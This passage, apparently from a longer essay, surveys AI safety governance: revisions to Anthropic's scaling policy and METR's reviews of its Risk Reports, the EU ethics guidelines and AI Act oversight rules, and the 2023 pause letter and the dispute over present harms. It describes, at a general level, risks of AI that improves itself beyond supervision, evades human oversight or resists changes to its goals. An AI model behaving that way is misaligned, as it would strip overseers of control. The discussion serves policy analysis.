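People still dispute what the original promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has argued that such commitments were always supposed to work by leading to regulation, and that a new kind of policy should be easy to revise. In the comments on his post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to a mast. Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Williams and Freund add that from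 2024 the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The critics are mostly right about this. The 2023 text includes the words "We commit to pause training", with an exception only for an extreme emergency. As late as May 2025, the first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers could reasonably take that literally, even with an exception further down.

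Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which also cover internal models if they pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more positively, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

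### The outside judgements of 2026

The Risk Reports gave outsiders something to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the first one. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also advised Anthropic on the 2023 version of the policy. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

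In the second report, a 186-page document from August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document.

METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That protection will weaken as Anthropic makes its models more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

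In November METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions and defended heavy redactions because the details might help others go faster. The new policy's threshold for automated research is a model that can double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already. If she is right, Anthropic now owes the public more monitoring, more security research and an outside review, but does not have to stop.

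On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the signers accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also said it had undercut its own safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that served its interests. At least 80 prominent people had signed by then, including Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signers, such as Guillaume Verdon, want AI to develop faster, and another, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded a competitor, xAI. The signers therefore didn't all object to the race itself, but they agreed that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its reputation.

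Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He conceded some mistakes, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility, and argued that a company can raise the industry's standards only if it is one of the leaders. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money: withholding its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026 because of their hacking ability, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and keeping biological filters so strict that biologists joked about them.

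The two sides contradict each other on lobbying. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports, while Amodei says the company wanted a stronger California law than the one that passed. His list is a weak answer on the pause because it mostly concerns misuse. The Mythos delay is still impressive. The scaling policy did not obviously require it, since the February version had no threshold for hacking, and the managers seem to have chosen it because they thought it was right. The delay shows that they are capable of restraint, but it gives no assurance that they or their successors will show it next time.

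### Whether the promises changed behaviour

Critics of the European AI guidelines popularised the charge of ethics washing in 2019, and it fits some of this history. The promises made the companies look responsible to recruits, investors and legislators, and the companies dropped several of them when they became expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers, such as military AI that kills people. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. He thought their culture needed to change as well as their rules.

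But Anthropic says it had to build its filters to comply with the policy, and a company that only wanted to look good would hardly have made them so strict that its paying customers complain. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and write that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The strongest results, though, are protections against misuse. The promises about loss of control were vaguer and harder to test, and the companies weakened them more. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised to let in independent evaluators, which would at least make such promises easier to check.

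The laws could also make the promises enforceable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine those that don't. But Anthropic wrote a document separate from its scaling policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, says this framework is weaker than the scaling policy and has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defends the separate document as another case where the company needed flexibility.

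## The European guidelines and the deleted section on long-term risk

While AI companies were writing promises about their own conduct, the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, asked a committee to write ethics guidelines for everyone who builds or uses AI. Dozens of similar guidelines came out in the same years. The committee's are unusually informative because two drafts became public before the final version, so anyone can compare the versions and see which fears the committee removed.

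### Fifty-two experts

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and gave it nine months. The group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the 52 members came from 28 countries and that 44% were women. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, was critical of the group's balance. In slides hosted by the European Parliament, he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society; only four of the 52 were philosophers.

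In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta count 26 members from companies and lobbying associations, exactly half the group. They point out that the software company SAP had its own expert in the group and was also represented by a lobbying association, and that the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that industry dominated the group.

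Smuha answers that no side could impose its views, because the group adopted its documents by consensus. Any member could also have published a dissent, and nobody did. These points address the worry that companies wrote things into the text, but they do much less to address the worry that companies kept things out, since under consensus a large bloc can stop a passage by refusing to agree to it. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but with half the seats, industry was unlikely to lose one.

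### The red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should ban. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems disguised as humans.

A leaked early draft with this list had a section on "Red Lines for the application of AI", which covered uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. When the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, the heading had become "Critical concerns raised by AI". The section covered the same four subjects, but the group added that its members had not agreed how far these areas raised concerns,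 and that it might shorten the list.

Both the heading and the demands had become milder. On scoring citizens, the section mostly called for a transparent procedure and, ideally, a way to opt out. But an earlier section of the same draft still stated that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". Perhaps nobody objected to this red line because it appeared in a section about rights and was called something else.

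Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the industry members had pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Pachl singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association DigitalEurope, who declined to comment. The leaked draft confirms that the wording changed. The evidence about who changed it comes mainly from people who lost the argument, although they were present and their accounts agree.

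The December draft gives some idea of the case against flat bans. Automatic identification can help catch fraudsters and people who finance terrorism, and the drafters even suggested that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties. A ban would either need exceptions for the uses people want or prevent them. This is a reason to draft red lines carefully, as legislators later did with face recognition, but only a weak reason to have none.

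The final text of April 2019 contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". The group did, however, add a rule that if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off, the AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged this addition in his slides. But the rule does not list any specific uses, so a company selling face recognition would decide for itself whether its product had an acceptable trade-off.

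### The section on long-term risk

The December draft also had a section on "potential longer-term concerns", with three examples that the group thought belonged to the very distant future. One was artificial consciousness. The group wrote that if machines could have experiences, people might create a great deal of suffering in them and might owe them rights. Another was artificial moral agents, systems that reach their own moral conclusions and act on them, which would make it hard to hold people responsible for what happens.

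Only the remaining example, a general AI that improves itself without supervision by building more powerful successors, is about loss of control in the full sense. This is more or less Good's intelligence explosion. The drafters explained in a footnote that such a system might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing guarantees that its goals stay the same through repeated redesign.

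The drafters admitted that these risks were speculative and that their probability might be very low. Because the harm could be very high, they recommended keeping the risks in mind and paying for research to reduce the uncertainty. Russell and colleagues had made the same modest argument for their research agenda after the 2015 open letter, and the drafters asked for even less.

Many members still objected to the section. The group noted in the draft that it had been "highly controversial" and asked the public for views. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records more than 500 comments on the draft. Smuha writes that the public was as divided on this subject as the experts, and that the members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Avin and Belfield responded in *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI* on behalf of the Cambridge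 centre that Tallinn, Price and Rees had founded. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2019) recalls that he helped Metzinger prepare text for the guidelines, but the group did not use it. So people who feared losing control of AI did try to get that fear into an official document.

Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Their article gives no response from either, and Smuha, who describes the dispute in some detail, does not mention any threats. If the report is right, the threats would have been hard to dismiss, because the draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose main paper has Floridi as first author and Dignum as a co-author. It would have been awkward to publish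 those principles after both had left.

Floridi had already dismissed such fears in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon. He called truly intelligent machines logically possible but utterly implausible, and worrying about them an irresponsible distraction from real problems. Dignum's objection seems to be more about responsibility. In *Responsible AI* (2026), slides from a 2025 talk, Dignum writes that AI "does not happen to us", because people design it and its effects depend on their choices, data and incentives. On this view, talk of machines that escape lets the people who build them avoid responsibility.

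Dignum is right that somebody is always responsible for an AI system, but the system may still not do what that person intended. Samuel found this when his checkers program kept beating him. The footnote in the December draft was about this case, in which the designers are careful and the system still comes to behave in ways they didn't intend. Floridi's objection has become much weaker since 2019, when AI systems were still narrow.

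Klöver and Fanta write that the section on long-term risks "disappeared completely", which is an exaggeration. The final text has a short paragraph saying that long-term concerns are imaginable and should be assessed regularly. A footnote adds that some members counted artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness and superintelligence among these concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic. The group deleted the explanation of each danger and the recommendation to fund research.

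### Two disputes in one headline

*No red lines*, subtitled "Industry defuses ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence", also covers the long-term section. It treats two disputes as one, although the sides were different. On the red lines, companies were defending products that they or their customers might want to sell. On the long-term risks, Klöver and Fanta themselves report that two prominent ethicists led the resistance. Smuha also writes that disagreements about general AI often did not follow the stakeholder groups. The article probably combines the disputes because Metzinger, one of the journalists' main sources, lost both.

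The difference matters because someone could consistently side with the critics in one dispute and not in the other. An ethicist who wants to ban the scoring of citizens may also want superintelligence left out of the text so that legislators concentrate on scoring. AlgorithmWatch, which published the English version of Klöver and Fanta's article, took a milder form of this position in 2025. It says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that outsized attention to superintelligence weakens AI governance.

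### Metzinger and ethics washing

When the guidelines came out, Metzinger attacked them in a newspaper essay, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said that it ignored long-term risks, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also thought the concept of "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy, and a dishonest company with reliable AI would do harm more effectively. Yet he had signed the guidelines, and in the same essay he called them the best in the world on the subject.

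Metzinger's slides define ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He made the term famous, but Wagner had already used it in 2018 in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger also saw the practice well beyond Brussels. In a 2021 interview with the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre, he said that Huawei, Google and other companies were making philosophers friendly offers in order to use them for ethics washing.

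If the charge is right, the guidelines should have delayed binding law, and there is some evidence that they did. The same expert group had to advise on legislation, and Klöver and Fanta report that this work had been on hold since November 2018 because the group feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. Pachl expected hard negotiations when this work resumed, since DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws.

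Most of the later evidence suggests the opposite. In June 2019 the same 52 people, including the industry members, published their policy recommendations. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that they opposed mass surveillance and the scoring of citizens. They also asked the Commission to consider binding rules for the "critical concerns". Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights group Access Now, another member, still found the document vague about red lines and enforcement, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). But the Commission published its plans for legislation in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

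Metzinger was also unhappy with the plans of 2020. He and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results, and that its few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". That may be true, but it fits poorly with the charge of ethics washing, because if the Commission ignored the ethicists and went ahead with a law, it was not using their debate to put the law off. Some companies may well have hoped for a delay, but the guidelines delayed the legislation by a few months at most.

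The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is also stricter about the red lines than the guidelines are. Article 5 bans social scoring and allows police to use live face recognition in public places only in narrow cases, such as a search for a missing person. Another article requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Autonomous weapons are the exception, because the Act does not cover military AI.

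### From human oversight to Article 14

One kind of control survived every draft. The December version listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, including "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". The final version has seven and puts "human agency and oversight" at the top. The guidelines describe three ways for people to be involved, which are easiest to see in an office that uses software to assess claims for benefits:

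- **Human in the loop.** A person can intervene in every decision. An official looks at each claim before the office refuses it. The guidelines warn that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human on the loop.** People can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it once it is running. The software decides most claims by itself, and an official who sees refusals suddenly double can step in.
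- **Human in command.** People oversee the system's overall effects, including its effects on society, and decide when to use it. The head of the office can withdraw it from disability claims, or altogether.

The December draft shows that the requirement was mainly a response to software that recommends decisions about individuals. The drafters wanted an employee to be free to depart from the recommendation. They discussed self-improving AI separately, in the section that the group later cut. One sentence of the requirement comes closer to safety research because it requires systems to keep behaving as intended when they get less feedback. Otherwise the requirement came from concern about claimants who cannot reach a person, and the drafters would very likely have included it even if they had never heard of superintelligence.

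The route from the guidelines into law is well documented. The European Commission says that the seven requirements guided its legislative work, and the preamble to the AI Act cites the 2019 guidelines by name. Article 14 of the Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or help to decide asylum claims. Providers must design them so that the person in charge can:

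1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. disregard or reverse it;
5. stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

For systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to have someone with the necessary training and authority oversee it.

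Wiener would have approved of the second item on the list, since he blamed "intellectual laziness" for most of the danger. But his argument about speed is also the best objection to Article 14, because a stop button helps only if somebody knows in time to press it. The Act requires providers to make oversight possible, but it can't ensure that the overseer pays attention, and an official who checks 300 recommendations a day will probably approve nearly all of them.

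### Loss of control comes back

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no special rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators who had been regulating hiring software and medical devices found that the world's best-known AI product did not fit their categories. The December 2018 draft had begun its section on long-term risk with the observation that all current AI was limited to particular domains. Five years later, the EU's negotiators were writing a chapter about general-purpose AI.

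Under that chapter, the most capable general-purpose models count as having "systemic risk", meaning they could do large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ten thousand chips that each do a million billion calculations per second would reach that total in about twelve days. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

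The EU's AI Act includes the fear that the expert group had reduced to a footnote. Its preamble lists risks that providers should consider, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. It attributes the concern about control to "international approaches". Negotiators settled the chapter on general-purpose models in December 2023, a month after the British government's summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. None of this shows that Metzinger's deleted section influenced anybody. It seems much more likely that the concern entered the law because of ChatGPT and the alarm about AI in 2023.

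A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Independent experts drafted it, with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2015 open letter, as one of the chairs. The chapter on safety and security names four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Providers must also examine whether a model can evade human oversight or tends to resist changes to its goals. Many of the EU's own experts had thought this kind of scenario unrealistic in 2019.

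The method resembles the companies' scaling policies, and companies still set many of their own thresholds, but the Commission can check their work and impose fines. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The phrase "red lines", which the expert group deleted, has come back too. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a meeting where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks nobody should ever permit, and how to define and enforce red lines against them. Industry took part again, this time including companies that build frontier models.

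In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have begun to apply. The National Law Review (July 2026) gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The main steps are now:

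| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on social scoring and other prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of these models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI "nudification" apps, which the Omnibus added |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, including Article 14 |
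| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | The same duties for AI built into regulated products, such as toys |

The rules are taking effect in the opposite order from what readers of the 2019 guidelines would have expected. Companies already have to assess whether people could lose control of their most powerful models, but the requirement that a person be able to overrule hiring software does not take effect for another year. Until then, rejected applicants must rely mainly on the EU's older data protection law, which lets them request human review only if the software made the decision alone.

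## The 2023 letters and the dispute over present harms

In 2023, alarm about losing control of AI centred on two short texts. An open letter in March asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. A one-sentence statement in May made no specific request, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed it. The alarm probably helped to bring loss of control into the EU's AI Act. Researchers who study AI's present harms objected that fear of future machines distracts people from those harms, and researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have argued about this ever since.

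### The letter that asked for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, so that systems that followed them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-generated material, legal liability for harm from AI, and public money for safety research.

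"Pause Giant AI Experiments," the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, presented its reasons as four questions: whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop minds that might one day replace us, and to "risk loss of control of our civilization." The institute's 2015 letter had avoided the subject of losing control. The 2023 letter raised it directly, though two of the four questions were about more ordinary social harms.

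By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Signers from outside the AI safety field included the economist Daron Acemoglu and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch, and that not every real signer agreed with the whole text.

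The proposal had practical problems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who had worked at Google, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested measuring the computing power used in training, which an inspector can check. The safety standard was harder to fix because nobody had a test that could show a model to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and METR's 2026 review of Anthropic suggests that nobody has one yet. The pause would therefore have either lasted for years or ended without the proof the signers wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw this at the time and asked for an indefinite pause instead.

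No pause followed. Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company had set that schedule itself, not in response to the letter. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. A year after the letter, the institute complained that companies had instead made vast investments in training ever larger systems.

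### Hinton and the sentence about extinction

Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the March letter, left Google at the beginning of May so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share all of it at once, whereas people teach each other slowly.

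Hinton mostly added credibility to the fear. Hagendorff's view that it belonged mainly to people without technical experience was hard to maintain once an inventor of the methods behind the new systems had given up a senior post to talk about it. But Hinton's opinion is not itself an argument, and his point about copies shows only that machines may learn faster than people, not what they will do.

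On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signers, including Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the 2009 panel, also signed.

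David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because it would draw a broader consensus than a long letter. It did, for much the same reason as the Asilomar principles had. The statement gives no probability and proposes no measures, so an executive could sign it and go on to approve the next training run. It doesn't mention loss of control either, so a person who feared only engineered viruses could sign it. Governments still paid attention. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", and in November he hosted a summit on AI safety.

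### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors reply

The first footnote of the Future of Life Institute's March letter cites a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell as evidence about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", though the four had said that no such AI existed. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that large language models string words together from patterns in their training text without understanding any of it, and that building ever larger ones wastes energy and reproduces the prejudices in the text. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

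Gebru and her three co-authors answered the letter within days. In a reply published by Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), they called the risks in the letter hypothetical and wrote that harm comes from "the acts of people and corporations". They listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold builders responsible for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs and artists whose work companies had taken.

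DAIR's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong. The signers asked about propaganda, wanted watermarks and liability, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The four agreed with them in their reply about watermarks and the leaders. But the letter does not mention discrimination, stolen data or the people who label and filter data, which were the subjects the four had spent their careers on. Hinton made the dispute worse by telling CNN that the concerns of earlier critics at Google, such as Gebru, were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

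Over the following months, critics of the two texts made several different claims, often in the same paragraph:

- Talk of extinction takes public attention away from present harms.
- It takes money and legislation away from them.
- It suits the AI companies, by making their products look powerful and hiding who is responsible.
- It comes from a suspect ideology.

A person can accept some of these and reject others, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

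### Whether the stories distract the public

In the magazine Noema, Blake Richards and three colleagues described how distraction might work. They wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and copy each other in deciding where to direct it. That is plausible, but fear of AI could also draw attention to present harms. Someone who reads that AI may kill everybody might become more suspicious of the software that sorts job applications.

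Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style the same across topics. All participants then rated the dangers of AI.

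The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, so at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would have looked significant by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
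| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction hypothesis. It is less than half a point on a ten-point scale, it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not appear in the larger third study. The one significant change in a rating of immediate harm was an increase: in the first study, readers of the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing such harm. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. If extinction stories distract individual readers at all, the effect is probably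 small.

The experiments are less informative about whether the two kinds of risk compete for limited attention. Participants who rate each danger separately can give both a high score, without having to choose between them as an editor with limited space would. The studies also included some rankings, which would be a better test, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the result more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

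Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give another reason to doubt that such stories capture the public's attention. They argue that campaigns about extinction have never mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in the story. When they tested messages on 1,063 respondents, concern rose with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for a foundation that wants the public to take AI risk more seriously, and in effect they advise people who fear a catastrophe to talk about present harms.

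### Money and legislation

Hoes and Gilardi's results do not apply to a foundation's budget or a parliament's timetable. A minister may read only one report on AI a month, and a foundation that pays for a laboratory on superintelligence cannot spend the same money on a legal clinic for benefits claimants. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether concern about future AI takes money and attention away from present harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

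The limited evidence mostly suggests that talk of extinction has not diverted attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and concludes that they are largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that the extinction debate was diverting resources and legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

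Some of the critics' funding went up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million for two, a rise from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Its support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $110,000 a year to more than $440,000. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on current harms. Funding did not collapse, but foundations plan their grants months ahead, and nobody knows what they would have given without the two letters. Spending on AI safety may also have grown faster, in which case the critics' share of the total would have shrunk.

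The summit of November 2023 is a better example of diversion for the critics than the EU's timetable. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they had left other harms to existing international and national processes, which is a fair reason for one meeting but would not be for a whole policy. The EU's rules on loss of control did take effect before its delayed protections for job applicants, but the delay came partly from late technical standards, and nothing suggests that worry about superintelligence held those up.

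### Whether the fear suits the companies

An editorial in *Nature* in June 2023 argued that talk of AI destroying humanity serves the technology companies' agenda. Such talk might attract investment by making their products seem powerful. It might also lead people to think of the software as an agent with its own will, and to blame it instead of its maker.

The second worry is valid regardless of anyone's motives. DAIR explained in its reply that people who imagine a mind behind the text trust it too much and forget that the builders are accountable. Legislators can address this by making companies liable however independently a system acts, and the March letter called for liability. Fear of losing control is arguably a reason for stricter liability, since a company that sells something it cannot control has less excuse than one whose customer misused a sound product.

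The companies' behaviour in 2023 gives the first worry some support. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which required nothing of them, but not the March letter, which would have stopped their work. This suggests that their public fear had limits and suited them only while it stayed general. Three research scientists at DeepMind did sign the March letter. Other executives found it just as useful to argue that such fears were a distraction. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges, and Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called the extinction debate an absurd use of the public's time. Even if companies benefit from fear of AI, the danger may still be real.

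The criticism that warnings overstate what AI can do has held up less well. In 2023, critics could reasonably call "human-competitive at general tasks" an exaggeration. That is much harder to argue now that long-standing critics of AI hype, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

### The argument about ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the ideas that they think lie behind both the hope and the fear. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, it stands for "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism". Roughly, these are movements to improve or transcend human nature through technology, settle space, reason better, do the most good per dollar, and prioritize the distant future. Their paper, which DAIR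 introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence back to Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicist attitudes survive in the movement and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

This may help explain why people at the companies who say AI could kill everyone are racing to build it. If they expect a superintelligence to bring either paradise or extinction, it makes some sense to want to build it themselves. But the argument is a weak objection to the fear, because where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Acemoglu and Winfield, for example, did not sign as cosmists, and people can object to a machine that might kill those alive today without caring about trillions of future people.

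Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, and compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, 40% of these basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and 19% were about present facts. Only 11% were about values, where one would expect most of the disagreement if ideology drove the dispute. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

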